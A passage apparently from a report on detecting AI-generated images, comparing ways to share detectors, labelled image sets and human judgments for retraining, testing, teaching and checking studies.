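|---|---|---|
| Retraining a detector on images it misses | The detector, a generator that defenders can modify, and varied test images | Private use by the detector's owner |
| Finding out where detectors fail | Difficult images with correct labels | A hidden test that returns scores |
| Training detectors on many generators | A large set of labelled images | A licence for researchers and detector companies |
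| Teaching professionals | A few dozen examples with explanations | A private class |
| Teaching the public | A few dozen examples with explanations | Public release of those examples only |
| Letting anyone check a study | Images, labels and individual answers | Full public release |

PROBE relied on public generators and benchmarks, but a company could use the method without publishing its own detector. Cao and colleagues released their code and models, which lets other defenders build on them but also gives forgers a fixed target. Large training sets can be shared under a licence. FOX, for example, trained on a dataset its paper abbreviates as XPV, which is apparently the licensed XPlainVerse.

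Public education has to be open to everyone, but it needs little material. The analysts' lesson used 57 images, fewer than any of the four tests described at the start. Testers could use crowd answers to choose good examples and publish only those images and their explanations.

Delaying release would harm detector development more than the checking of old studies, which researchers can do at any time. Detectors need images from current generators. RINE's detection rate on X fell by almost half in under three years, so a set released two years late would be much less useful for keeping a detector up to date.

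The best reason to publish individual answers is that they let other people check the study. Readers can tell from the analyst paper's summary figures that its main estimate is wrong, but they need the individual judgments to calculate a new one with a proper margin of error. Kamali and colleagues have published those judgments, along with the images. The release would be of little use to a developer, because it has only about 26 judgments per image, all on pictures from 2024 generators.
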